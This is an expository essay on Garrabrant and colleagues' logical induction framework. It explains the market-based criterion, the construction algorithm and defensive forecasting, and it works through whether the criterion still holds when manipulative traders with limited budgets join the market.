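# Logical induction with adversarial traders: when Garrabrant's market-price criterion survives manipulation

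## Prices on mathematical sentences and what an adversarial trader is

Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and of revising those probabilities as proofs come in. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues developed it in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 30 percent is then an offer to buy or sell that share at 30 cents. The probabilities satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profit from them while risking only a limited amount.

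Once people rely on a price, some of them will want to manipulate it. The question is whether prices can still meet the criterion, exactly or approximately, when some traders try to distort them. The answer depends a good deal on what the criterion forbids, so the definitions need care.

### Why a digit of pi needs a price

Someone who knows how to calculate π already has all the information needed to determine whether the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" is true, whereas no amount of thinking will reveal how a coin landed in the next room. But until they do the calculation, they are uncertain about the digit, and with ten digits to choose from, a probability of 10 percent seems about right.

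Ordinary probability theory does not allow that answer. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then the claim that it is a 7 is a theorem of arithmetic, and every sentence implies it, including "1+1=2". So the claim must be at least as probable as "1+1=2", which has probability 1. If the digit is something else, the same argument gives the claim probability 0. The statistician I. J. Good noticed this problem in 1950.

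One repair is to apply the rule only after somebody has proved the implication. That allows 10 percent, but it also allows 3 percent or 95 percent, and the problem is to say which numbers are sensible before anyone has found a proof.

Garrabrant and colleagues base their criterion on betting. A traditional argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them is open to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that each look fair at that person's own odds but together guarantee a loss. This standard is too strict for mathematics because, as the philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out, a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the other party doesn't. The logical induction criterion keeps the betting test but relaxes it in two ways. It covers only strategies that a computer can produce reasonably fast, and prices fail only if one of those strategies can win an unlimited amount.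 The market can therefore lose many bets and still meet the criterion.

### The definitions

A *pricing* is a computable rule that gives every sentence of a formal language a rational number between 0 and 1. A *market* is a computable sequence of pricings P₁, P₂, P₃, …, one for each day. If Pₙ(φ) = 0.5, then on day n anyone may buy or sell shares of the sentence φ at 50 cents. We can imagine a market maker who posts these prices and has to accept every order.

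A *deductive process* supplies the proofs. Formally, it is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …, where Dₙ contains every sentence announced by day n. In the standard example, Dₙ contains all theorems of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. A sentence is *settled* once the announced theorems determine whether it is true or false.

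A *plausible world* on day n is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence that respects the logical connectives ("and", "or", "not") and makes everything in Dₙ true. A plausible world can therefore contain mathematically impossible claims. For example, until the deductive process has announced enough to exclude it, there is a plausible world in which the 87,653rd digit of π is both a 7 and an 8. The definition is deliberately this weak because a computer can check the connectives in finite time, whereas no general procedure can check full consistency with the axioms.

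A *trader* is a sequence of strategies T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. The strategy for day n is a rule that takes the price history, including that day's prices, and returns buy and sell orders. It has the form

Tₙ = ξ₁·(φ₁ − price of φ₁) + … + ξₖ·(φₖ − price of φₖ),

where each bracket means "buy one share at today's price" and each ξ is the number of shares, negative for a sale. The ξ's must be continuous functions of the prices. A trader may buy less and less of φ as its price climbs towards 50 cents, but may not buy at 49.99 and suddenly sell at 50. Without this condition some sentences would have no workable price at all. A sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents is the standard case.

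A trader can profit from inconsistent prices without any information about what the sentences mean. One example trader in the 2016 paper compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", then buys the cheaper sentence and sells the more expensive one, in amounts equal to the price difference.

A trader is *efficiently computable* if some program can write down its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The running time can grow like n² or n¹⁰ but not like 2ⁿ. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) remark in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter presentation of the framework, that the choice of a polynomial limit is not crucial to the definition. Changing the limit changes the criterion, because it changes which traders must be unable to exploit the market.

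A trader's *net worth* in a plausible world W is its cash plus the value of its shares, or W(T₁ + … + Tₙ), where a share is worth one dollar if W makes the sentence true and nothing otherwise. Suppose a trader spends 5 dollars on ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. Once the deductive process outputs "φ or ψ", those shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every remaining plausible world. The trader is then at least 5 dollars ahead, even if nobody ever proves φ or ψ separately.

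With these pieces in place, Garrabrant and colleagues define exploitation as follows. A trader *exploits* a market, relative to a deductive process, if the set of values

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W is a plausible world on day n }

has a lower bound and no upper bound. The market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and a market that meets the criterion is a *logical inductor*.

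### Fifty cents for "1+1=2"

In the paper's example, a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day forever, and a trader buys one share a day.

Suppose the deductive process settles the sentence on day 11. Until then, there are plausible worlds in which 1+1 is not 2 and the shares are worthless. By the end of day 10 the trader has spent 5 dollars, so its net worth in those worlds is −5 dollars. On day 11 those worlds are ruled out, and the trader holds eleven shares worth a dollar each, for which it paid 5.50. It is now 5.50 ahead in every plausible world, and it gains another 50 cents each day after that. In general, if the sentence is settled on day t, the trader's net worth never falls below a loss of 50 cents × (t − 1), and it can grow without limit. Buying one share a day is a very easy strategy to compute, so this market fails the criterion.

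Now suppose a trader on the other side sells one share of "1+1=2" every day, perhaps to make the public doubt arithmetic. From day 11 onwards, the seller has a loss in every plausible world, and it grows by 50 cents a day without limit. The seller does not exploit the market. The market fails the criterion because a buyer could profit at those prices, whether or not one actually trades, since the criterion covers every efficiently computable trader that could trade at them.

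### What the criterion delivers

A surprising number of good properties of the prices follow from this one condition. Most of the proofs show that an efficient trader could get rich by exploiting prices that lacked the property.

Under the criterion, for example, prices must converge. If the price of φ fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at each high, earning at least 20 cents a round without ever holding more than one share. The cap on holdings matters because a trader that bought bigger and bigger batches would risk more and more between sales, and its net worth might have no lower bound.

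The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning they form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms. Theorems go to 1, refutable sentences go to 0, and if two sentences exclude each other, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices. A sentence that the axioms can neither prove nor refute has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1, because otherwise a trader could exploit the market. If the price sank towards zero, for example, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25, another at 12.5, and so on, and never spend more than a dollar. The holdings would grow without end, and there would always be a plausible world in which every share pays out. The definition of exploitation is generous enough to include this, even though the trader may never be able to cash in.

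A logical inductor can learn to price theorems near one dollar long before their proofs appear. This is more impressive than getting theorems right in the limit, which only requires pricing everything at zero and moving a sentence to one dollar when its proof appears. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes an extremely long time to run and admits no general proof of the fact. The sentence "on input n the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, but its proof might not come until long after day n. In a logical inductor, the price of the nth such sentence on day n still approaches one dollar as n grows. The same is true of any list of theorems that a program can generate efficiently, however long the proofs. If the prices kept dipping below 95 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at a dip, wait for the proof and collect at least 5 cents.

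When a sequence of sentences has no pattern to find, prices settle on the frequency with which the sentences are true. For example, each sentence might say that a very distant digit of π is a 7, where the Ackermann function, which grows far faster than any exponential, determines the digit's position. If no efficient method can predict these digits, the price on day n approaches 10 cents. The distance matters because a trader can calculate the plain nth digit of π in time polynomial in n, so the day-n price of a sentence about that digit has to approach the actual answer.

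A logical inductor can also handle sentences about its own prices. For example, for each day n there is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. If that price is clearly below 80 cents, the sentence is true and therefore underpriced, and if it is clearly above, the sentence is false and therefore overpriced. As n grows, the prices of these sentences converge to 80 cents.

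These results all describe what happens eventually, and no computable rule bounds how long a logical inductor can take to price a given theorem near 1. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical.

### What makes a trader adversarial

A trader is defined only by its strategy, not by malice or wealth. But in ordinary speech, people call a trader adversarial for several different reasons, and whether the prices stay reliable depends on which one applies. The distinctions below are not in the 2016 paper.

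The logical induction criterion takes a sequence of prices as given and tests each trader against it separately, as if on historical data, so traders do not move prices. A trader can distort a price only by helping to set it. Traders do help set prices in real exchanges and in the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues use to construct a logical inductor, where each day's prices respond to the combined orders of many traders. An adversarial trader must therefore take part in setting prices, whereas the trader who shows that the criterion has failed can be entirely hypothetical.

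The most familiar adversary is the *manipulator*, who gains from the price itself being wrong and will accept trading losses to make it so. For example, a firm selling a cipher that is secure only if a certain conjecture holds might buy shares in the conjecture to make it look likely. The two important quantities are the manipulator's *budget*, which is the most it can lose in any plausible world, and the *distortion* it achieves with that budget. Distortion is the gap between the actual price and the sentence's truth value or, if the sentence is still open, the price that would have held without the manipulator.

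Other traders are a concern because of their resources. A trader with unlimited funds can keep losing forever, as the seller of "1+1=2" does. A trader with more than polynomial computing time is not covered by the criterion, so it may make unlimited profits even from prices that meet it. Neither needs to be malicious. For example, a trader that could calculate distant digits of π before everyone else and bet on them would take the market's money but also improve its prices.

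An adversary can also attempt *outcome manipulation*, which means changing whether an event comes true, or how it is judged, to win a bet on it. This is impossible for most of mathematics, since nobody can change a digit of π, for example. But Garrabrant and colleagues note that the framework's basic sentences could also describe the bits of a webcam image, which a trader could change by walking in front of the camera. Even within arithmetic, some sentences are about the market's own prices, so moving the price changes the answer. This kind of adversary does not need the price to be wrong, and the forecast may turn out accurate because someone manipulated the outcome to match it.

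Finally, a trader may deceive other traders for later profit. It buys conspicuously, waits for others to take the rising price as news, and sells to them at the peak. Unlike the manipulator, it aims not to lose money overall. Deception is impossible under the bare criterion, because each hypothetical trader faces a fixed sequence of prices alone. It becomes possible once several traders help set the prices and some of them base their orders on the price history, as the definition of a strategy allows.

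### What "survives" could mean

On the strictest reading, the criterion survives manipulation if the sequence of prices, including any distortions, is still a logical inductor. This test is both more lenient and more severe than one would expect.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both satisfy the logical induction criterion or neither does. In their example, setting every price to zero on day 23 does not affect whether a market is a logical inductor. A manipulator could even control every price for the first million days, and the market would still be a logical inductor provided that its later prices were those of one.

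The criterion is very strict about permanent mispricing, at least for settled sentences. The following argument is derived from the definitions and is not a theorem in the paper. Suppose the deductive process outputs "1+1=2" on the first day, and a manipulator then holds its price below one dollar by 1/n dollars on day n. The price converges to the truth, but a trader who buys one share a day earns 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... dollars. That sum takes more than 12,000 days to reach 10 dollars, yet it has no upper limit. The trader risks nothing because the sentence is already settled, so the market fails the criterion. It also fails if the gap is 1/n² dollars, because the trader can buy n shares on day n and earn the same sum.

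So there is also reason to care about approximate survival, where prices stay close to what they should be even if the market violates the criterion. The standard of closeness is obvious for settled sentences but less so for open ones, since many different sequences of prices are logical inductors and they can disagree about an open sentence on any given day. For open sentences, we can only compare the prices with those of the same market without the manipulator, and that comparison depends on how the market sets its prices.

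Someone who has to act on a price on a particular day will also want some assurance that the distortion is small by then. The criterion alone cannot provide this, because a logical inductor can begin with any finite sequence of prices, however absurd. Guaranteeing it requires further facts about the mechanism, the manipulator's budget and the other traders.

No single published theorem seems to settle whether the criterion survives adversarial traders in any of these senses. The exact answers have to come from applying the lemmas that Garrabrant and colleagues use to build their algorithm to a case they were not written for. The theory of combining advice from unreliable forecasters applies to finite stretches of time, and the economics of markets applies to traders who expect manipulation. The evidence on how people behave when someone tries to move a price comes from experiments and the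 record of real prediction markets.

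## How the algorithm finds prices no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that some sequence of prices meets the logical induction criterion by giving an algorithm that computes one. The existence of such prices is not obvious, because there are infinitely many efficiently computable traders, all of them can react to the prices, and a price that defeats one might make another rich. Roughly, the algorithm adds all the efficient traders together into one trader, and each day it searches for prices at which that trader gains almost nothing.

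The algorithm has three parts. MarketMaker finds prices that a single known strategy cannot exploit, Budgeter limits what a trader can lose, and TradingFirm adds the traders together into a single strategy.

### MarketMaker: prices that defeat one strategy

MarketMaker takes the price history and one trader's strategy for day n. The strategy is a formula, so MarketMaker can compute what the trader would order at any prices it might set.

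Suppose the strategy involves only one sentence φ. Let p be the price of φ and ξ(p) the number of shares the trader orders at that price. If φ is true, the trader gains ξ(p)·(1 − p). If φ is false, it gains −ξ(p)·p. The trader cannot profit if it orders no shares, buys at $1, or sells at $0, so MarketMaker needs a price at which one of these happens.

To show that there always is one, Garrabrant and colleagues define a price-adjustment map:

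fix(p) = max(0, min(1, p + ξ(p))).

The map adds the number of shares ordered to the price and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. "Logical Induction" acknowledges that adding shares to dollars makes no economic sense, but a price that the map leaves unchanged is what MarketMaker needs. If fix(p) = p, either the order is zero or a cut-off is holding the price in place, which means the trader is buying at a dollar or selling at zero.

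Take a trader who thinks φ is worth 60 cents and orders 3·(0.6 − p) shares:

| Price | Shares ordered | Price after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| $0.00 | 1.8 | $1.00 |
| $0.20 | 1.2 | $1.00 |
| $0.50 | 0.3 | $0.80 |
| $0.60 | 0 | $0.60 |
| $0.80 | −0.6 | $0.20 |
| $1.00 | −1.2 | $0.00 |

At 60 cents the trader orders nothing, so the map leaves the price unchanged. Applying the map repeatedly from 50 cents would not find this price. It gives 80 cents, 20 cents and a dollar, then alternates between zero and a dollar forever. The proof uses the map only to show that a suitable price exists.

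If a stubborn trader buys one share of φ at any price, then fix(p) = 1 for every p, so MarketMaker charges a dollar for a share that can never be worth more than a dollar. If the trader is a manipulator who wants φ to look certain, it succeeds but makes no money. Prices that keep one trader from profiting need not be sensible. They become sensible only when the strategy includes the orders of other traders who would profit from the mistake.

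With many sentences, a list of prices is a point in a cube with one dimension per sentence. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, every continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. With one sentence, this means that a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal. At an unchanged point, the argument about cut-offs applies to each sentence separately, so the trader's total gain is zero or less in every world.

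The fixed point may involve irrational numbers, but the definition of a market requires rational prices. For example, a trader who orders 1 − 2p² shares orders nothing only at a price of 1/√2, or about 70.71 cents. MarketMaker therefore finds rational prices at which the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, which is about a tenth of a cent on day 10. At 70 cents, this trader would buy 0.02 shares and gain 0.6 cents if φ were true, which exceeds the day 10 limit. At 70.7 cents, it would gain less than a hundredth of a cent.

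MarketMaker finds such prices by trying every finite list of rational prices in turn until one passes. Each test is finite because a strategy mentions only finitely many sentences and MarketMaker prices all others at zero, so it only has to check every way of making the mentioned sentences true or false. The search always ends because the trader's gain varies continuously with the prices, so any rational prices close enough to the fixed point will pass.

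Over all days, the permitted gains add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, so a trader who faces MarketMaker's prices every day never gains a full dollar and does not exploit them. This holds in every world, even those that contradict the announced theorems. MarketMaker does not use the deductive process.

### Budgeter: stopping traders who have lost too much

Giving MarketMaker the sum of all the traders fails because one trader's losses can hide another's gains. For example, if one trader buys "1+1=2" every day and another sells it, their trades cancel out at every price, so MarketMaker could leave the price at 50 cents forever. The buyer would then exploit the market even though the two traders together would gain nothing. The seller can keep trading this way only because nothing limits its losses.

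Budgeter imposes a limit. It takes a trader and a budget of b dollars and, for each plausible world, compares what the trader would lose today with the money it has left, meaning b plus the net worth of its past trades. It then multiplies the whole of today's order by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of

1 / max(1, today's loss ÷ money left).

Budgeter multiplies each of the trader's orders by a factor. If the day's loss would not exceed the trader's remaining budget in any plausible world, the factor is 1 and the order goes through unchanged. If the trader would lose twice its remaining budget in some plausible world, the factor is at most one half. Once the original trader's net worth has fallen to −b or less in a plausible world, where b is its starting budget, Budgeter cancels all its later orders.

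For example, take a trader with a $5 budget who sells four shares of "1+1=2" a day at 50 cents each. In worlds where the sentence is true, the trader loses $2 a day. After two days it has $1 left, so on the third day Budgeter cuts the order from four shares to two. The trader loses its last dollar and never trades again.

Every budgeted trader trades normally until the day it would exceed its budget b, trades up to the limit on that day, and then stops. The set of plausible worlds only shrinks, so no world can appear later in which the losses were larger. The trader's net worth therefore never falls below −b in any plausible world.

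The scaling factor depends on the money left, which is fixed by earlier days, and on today's loss, which varies continuously with today's prices. The factor is therefore a continuous function of today's prices, so Budgeter's output is still a strategy that MarketMaker can accept.

Once the deductive process outputs a theorem, traders who bought it can no longer lose money on it, while everyone who sold it is certain to lose money.

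Budgeter can also stop a good trader too early. A trader that buys shares in a theorem years before its proof appears may use up a small budget in the worlds where the theorem is false, and Budgeter does not let it trade again when the proof arrives. But a trader that exploits the market has, by definition, a limit on its losses, and Budgeter never changes its orders if the budget is above that limit.

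### TradingFirm: adding up every efficient trader

TradingFirm needs a list of all efficiently computable traders. No general method can tell whether a program runs in polynomial time, so Garrabrant and colleagues pair every program with every polynomial f and run the program for at most f(n) steps on day n. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, the trader places no order that day. The resulting list contains only efficiently computable traders and includes each of them at least once.

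Trader k starts trading on day k. Since no single budget suits everyone, the firm includes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b and gives that copy the weight 2^(−k−b):

firm's order on day n = Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) · (trader k's order, limited to budget b).

This infinite sum is computable because only the first n traders are active on day n, and each has a computable threshold above which the budget limit cannot matter yet. A trader's copies with budgets above that threshold all place the same order, so their weights add up to a single number.

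The firm can never lose more than 2 dollars. A copy with budget b loses at most b, so the worst total is

Σₖ 2^(−k) · Σ_b b·2^(−b) = 1 · 2 = 2.

If any trader on the list exploits the market, then so does the firm. Suppose trader k exploits it. Missing the first k − 1 days changes its net worth by only a limited amount, so it still exploits the market when it starts on day k. Choose a budget b that never restricts it, and let X be the net worth of that copy. The other copies together lose at most 2 dollars, so the firm's net worth is at least

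2^(−k−b)·X − 2.

X has no upper limit, so neither does the firm's net worth. Since the firm also never loses more than 2 dollars, it exploits the market.

Each day, the complete algorithm gives the firm's combined strategy to MarketMaker and adopts the prices that MarketMaker returns. At those prices, the firm's total profit always stays below one dollar, so the firm does not exploit the market. Therefore no trader on the list exploits it either, and the prices meet the logical induction criterion.

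The same inequalities limit what each trader can win, although the paper does not state this limit. If trader k never risks more than b dollars and wins X dollars, then 2^(−k−b)·X − 2 < 1, because the firm's net worth stays below 1. X is therefore less than 3·2^(k+b). For traders that never risk more than 5 dollars, the limit is about 98,000 dollars for trader 10 and about 10³² dollars for trader 100. These limits satisfy the criterion, which only requires the winnings to be finite, but they are too large to reassure anyone who has to use the prices soon.

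### Why strategies must be continuous

Brouwer's theorem does not hold for maps that jump. For example, a standard construction from Gödel's work gives an arithmetic sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. Suppose a trader buys one share of this sentence if the price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise. The price-adjustment map then sends every price below 50 cents to a dollar and every other price to zero, so it leaves no price unchanged.

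This trader also profits at every price. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true, and the trader has bought a share that pays a dollar for less than 50 cents. If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, and the trader has sold a worthless share for at least 50 cents. Even if it waited for the deductive process to settle each bet before making the next, so that it never risked more than 50 cents, it would gain at least 50 cents a round forever. If the criterion covered traders like this, no market could meet it.

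A continuous trader has to change its order gradually as the price changes. It might buy one share at prices up to 49 cents, reduce its order steadily to zero at 50 cents, and then sell steadily more until it sells one share at 51 cents. MarketMaker can then set the price at 50 cents, where the trader orders nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on precision. Traders can see the prices, but a small enough change in a price barely affects their orders.

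The transition can become steeper over time, so that on day n a trader places a full order once the price is 1/n away from 50 cents. If the price differed from 50 cents by more than some fixed amount, such as 5 cents, on infinitely many days, that trader could keep winning without limit. The price therefore converges to 50 cents, or to 80 cents for sentences that set the threshold there.

When each day's sentence is true exactly if its own price that day is below 50 cents, the price ends up sometimes just below 50 cents and sometimes at or just above it, in a pattern that efficient traders cannot predict. If the price were 50 cents every day, all the sentences would be false and a trader could profit by selling them. The proportion of these sentences that are true comes arbitrarily close to one half again and again.

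Garrabrant and colleagues mention that the requirement could be relaxed by letting a strategy specify a range of acceptable orders at some prices instead of a single order. This would allow the trader who switches at 50 cents, provided that at exactly 50 cents it accepted any order between buying one share and selling one. Shizuo Kakutani's extension of Brouwer's theorem covers this case. The relaxed rule would still exclude a trader who insists on selling a full share at exactly 50 cents.

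### Defensive forecasting, an earlier version of the idea

The central step in MarketMaker is older than logical induction. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, proved a version for one yes-or-no event at a time. A player called Forecaster announces probabilities, and a player called Skeptic tries to discredit them by betting at the odds they imply. On each round:

1. Skeptic announces a continuous function S that gives the size of its bet for every possible forecast.
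2. Forecaster announces a probability p.
3. A third player, Reality, announces the outcome y, which is 1 or 0.
4. Skeptic's capital changes by S(p)·(y − p).

Forecaster can always prevent Skeptic's capital from growing. If S is zero at some forecast, Forecaster chooses that forecast. Otherwise S never changes sign, and Forecaster announces 1 if S is always positive and 0 if it is always negative. This strategy is MarketMaker for a single sentence, and it uses continuity in the same way. The proof assumes nothing about Reality, which may even choose the outcome against Forecaster after hearing the forecast.

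Much like TradingFirm, Vovk and colleagues combine many small betting strategies, each of which bets that forecasts near some value are too low or too high. Since the combined strategy cannot make money, the forecasts are calibrated. If Forecaster gives enough events a probability near 30 percent, about 30 percent of them happen.

The statistician Philip Dawid gave an example similar to the self-denying sentence, in which an event happens exactly when its forecast probability is below one half. The defensive forecasts then converge to one half, and no continuous test can detect a problem with them. But a test that distinguished sharply between forecasts below one half and all others would show that they are badly calibrated. To pass tests like that, a forecaster has to add some randomness to its forecasts.

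Finding a defensive forecast for a single event is easy. Vovk and colleagues locate the zero of Skeptic's function by repeatedly halving an interval, and ten halvings were enough for their experiments. In one experiment, they ran the method on 1,000 random bits followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. The forecasts stayed near one half during the random bits, fell fairly quickly during the zeros, and rose again during the ones, slowing around one half.

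*Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* later extended the theorem to forecasts with many components, which is closer to pricing many sentences at once, and *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) extended it to more general kinds of outcome. Perdomo and Recht's *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) surveys these methods, which they consider underappreciated, and credits Vovk, Takemura and Shafer with the original proposal.

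Defensive forecasting gives a stronger guarantee in one respect, because Skeptic's capital never rises, whereas MarketMaker lets the firm gain up to 2^(−n) dollars on day n. But Forecaster only defeats the particular strategy or mixture that Skeptic announces, and it learns each outcome before the next round. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm handles every efficiently computable strategy, and it has to price sentences that may take centuries to prove or may have no proof. Bets can stay open indefinitely, so Budgeter has to measure losses in plausible worlds rather than wait for results.

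### What the market maker has to know in advance

Both guarantees depend on who moves first. Vovk and colleagues also describe a game in which Forecaster announces the probability before Skeptic chooses a bet. Skeptic can then react to the exact number, and its bet may jump as the forecast crosses one half. The theorem applies only when Skeptic commits in advance to a bet that is a continuous function of the forecast. Skeptic need not reveal its plans for later rounds, as *Predictions as statements and decisions* points out.

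MarketMaker likewise needs a formula for how the firm's orders depend on a price before it sets that price. Traders on an ordinary exchange rarely provide one. A limit order, which instructs a broker to buy only below a stated price, reveals a small part of a trader's strategy, and the trader can cancel it a moment later.

TradingFirm's list includes every efficiently computable strategy, so a trader on the list gains no advantage by hiding which one it uses. A trader whose orders depend on anything besides the date and the price history, such as a coin toss or a private tip, may not be on the list. Traders whose orders jump as prices change are not on it either. If orders from outside the algorithm are to help set the price, MarketMaker needs a formula for them too.

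The market maker needs far more computing power than the traders it defeats. On day n it runs up to n programs, combines their strategies and then searches for prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues do not give a running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the candidate prices.

### Manipulators who are already in the sum

The proof makes no assumption about what traders want. TradingFirm's list contains every efficiently computable strategy, including those of traders who buy falsehoods, sell theorems or try to hold a price at 90 cents regardless of the evidence. The theorem therefore covers every efficiently computable manipulator, and the prices meet the criterion with all of them trading.

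Because of the weights, the copies of trader k can together cost the firm at most 2^(1−k) dollars, or one dollar for the first trader, 50 cents for the second and 25 cents for the third. A manipulator also loses influence as it loses money. For every dollar that its original strategy loses in some plausible world, another copy reaches its budget and stops, which halves the total weight of the remaining copies.

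A toy market with two traders shows the effect. Suppose the deductive process outputs "1+1=2" on the first day. Each day, a manipulator sells one share whatever the price, and an honest trader buys 4·(1 − p) shares at price p. These are their total orders after weighting, before any of the manipulator's copies stop. The orders balance at 75 cents, so the manipulator's original strategy loses 25 cents a day. After four days it has lost a dollar, the copy with a budget of one dollar stops, and the manipulator's daily sale falls to half a share. The price rises to 87.5 cents. The original strategy takes eight days to lose its next dollar and sixteen to lose the one after that, so the price reaches 93.75 cents on day 13, about 96.9 cents on day 29 and about 98.4 cents on day 61. The distortion shrinks towards zero, and the manipulator's copies lose a total of 2 dollars to the honest trader.

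These toy prices still do not meet the criterion. Someone who bought one share every day would gain a dollar in the first four days, another in the next eight, another in the next sixteen, and so on without limit. The full algorithm also has that buyer on its list, and the buyer's orders help close the gap faster. The criterion survives manipulation because the sum also includes the traders who would profit from correcting the manipulated prices.

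All the traders together, including copies, can lose at most 2 dollars, so a manipulator cannot get around the limit by registering the same strategy under many different programs. An earlier place on the list does help, and the order is arbitrary, so whoever writes the list could put a manipulator first and let it account for up to half of the firm's total possible losses. The prices would still form a logical inductor, but they could be badly wrong for a long time.

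## A manipulator with a limited budget

A real manipulator may not be on TradingFirm's list. It might need a week of supercomputer time to compute each day's orders, or it might be a person who changes plans on a whim. Such an outsider can also trade with its own money at full weight. Suppose an outsider, trader A, joins the market, and MarketMaker sets each day's prices against the combined orders of A and the firm.

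The manipulator A must submit its orders as a continuous formula of the kind MarketMaker accepts, and its net loss must never exceed c dollars in any plausible world. Its motive, computing time and knowledge of the other traders don't matter. Garrabrant and colleagues do not consider this case, but the argument below settles it using only their lemmas.

### Why the criterion survives

MarketMaker keeps the combined gain of everyone it trades against below one dollar, so on every day and in every world

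firm's net worth + A's net worth < 1.

In a plausible world, A's net worth is at least −c. Therefore

firm's net worth < 1 + c.

Because the firm's gains are bounded above, it does not exploit the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if any efficient trader exploits a sequence of prices, the firm does too, and their proof holds however the prices were produced. So no efficient trader exploits these prices, and they still satisfy the criterion exactly for any finite c.

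If a program writes A's formulas, the prices are computable and form a logical inductor. If a person makes up the formulas from day to day, the prices may not be computable, and then they are not a market under the paper's definition. The inequalities still hold, though, and no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

The market's operator can enforce the loss limit without trusting A by running A's orders through Budgeter with a budget of c dollars. The argument also covers a group of manipulators. If ten outsiders can each lose at most 5 dollars, their combined orders are those of a single trader who can lose at most 50. The argument fails only if no fixed number limits the total loss, for example because a sponsor keeps adding to the budget.

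The inequality also shows where a manipulator's money goes. Without A, the firm can gain at most one dollar. With a manipulator who is willing to lose 100 dollars, it can gain up to 101, because every dollar A loses is available for the other traders to win. For trader k on the list, if it never risks more than b dollars, the ceiling on its lifetime winnings rises from 3·2^(k+b) to

(3 + c)·2^(k+b).

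### Profits earned honestly and spent on a lie

A patient manipulator might try to get around its budget by trading well for years and then spending the profits on one big distortion. This works only up to a point. The firm never loses more than 2 dollars, so A's net worth in any plausible world is less than

1 + 2 = 3.

A gains less than 3 dollars over its lifetime, no matter how clever it is. Its profits and original budget together are therefore always less than 3 + c dollars. Even if A spends all of that on a lie, the firm's total gain stays below 1 + c, because that limit depends only on how much of its original budget A can lose.

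A can earn more when there are other outsiders in the market. If a second outsider is willing to lose 1,000 dollars, A could win most of that money and use it for manipulation later, but its lifetime gain would stay below 1,003 dollars. In general, the limit is 3 dollars plus the budgets of all the other outsiders, so a manipulator can gain more in a market full of careless traders than in one where it faces only the firm. The criterion survives in both markets.

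### Every logical inductor could contain such a trader

There is also an argument in the other direction. In *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* (2019), John Wentworth argues that any prices meeting the criterion could have come from a market that contains all the efficient traders plus one more. Roughly, it goes as follows:

1. Take a sequence of prices that meets the criterion, and work out what the efficient traders would together order at those prices.
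2. Add a trader M who places exactly the opposite orders.
3. The orders now cancel out, so the market clears at those prices.
4. Whatever the efficient traders gain, M loses. Their gains are limited because the prices meet the criterion, so M's losses are limited too.

The fourth step depends on the criterion. If the prices were exploitable, M could place the opposite orders for a while but would eventually exceed any budget.

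The post does not fully justify that step. The criterion limits what each trader can win, but there are infinitely many traders, and the post's condition that their total budget be finite does not limit their total winnings. Suppose trader k can win at most 4^k dollars at these prices and has weight 2^(−k). The weighted winnings could then be 2, 4, 8, 16 dollars and so on, and M would have to lose the total. The argument works if the weights can depend on the prices. Each trader's winnings have some limit, so a small enough weight can keep trader k's contribution below 2^(−k) dollars, and the contributions then total less than one dollar. The post does not specify the budgets, so this repair is possible, but there may be no program that can find the right weights.

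Another problem with the third step is that many prices may clear the market. If M's formula is the exact opposite of the firm's, their orders cancel at every possible price. MarketMaker takes the first suitable prices it finds, which might be zero for every sentence.

M can fix this by adding a second order that pulls each price towards its target. Let q be the target price of a sentence, p the price MarketMaker is considering, and λ a large number. M's formula becomes

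−(firm's order at p) + λ·(q − p).

The firm's order cancels out, leaving a total order of λ·(q − p) shares. If p ≠ q, this order would gain at least λ·(q − p)² dollars in some world. MarketMaker rejects prices at which the gain could exceed 2^(−n) dollars, so M needs a λ large enough to rule out prices too far from q.

Suppose the target q on day 10 is 60 cents, and MarketMaker allows a gain of about a tenth of a cent. With λ = 1, a price of 59 cents fails because the order would gain 0.41 cents if the sentence were true. A price of 59.9 cents passes because the possible gain is 0.04 cents. With λ = 10, the possible gain at 59.9 cents is 0.4 cents, so that price fails. Only finitely many candidates come before q in MarketMaker's search, so some value of λ rules them all out and MarketMaker chooses exactly q.

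The extra order costs M nothing, because at the target price it is an order for zero shares. M's actual trades are the opposite of the firm's, as in the original argument. Budgeter would shrink the very large orders that M would place at other prices, so the limit on M's losses has to come from the trades it actually makes. MarketMaker gives nonzero prices to only finitely many sentences each day, so this version covers only logical inductors that do the same.

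A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that M takes the other side of the firm's orders here. In the original algorithm no trader does this, because MarketMaker absorbs the orders itself.

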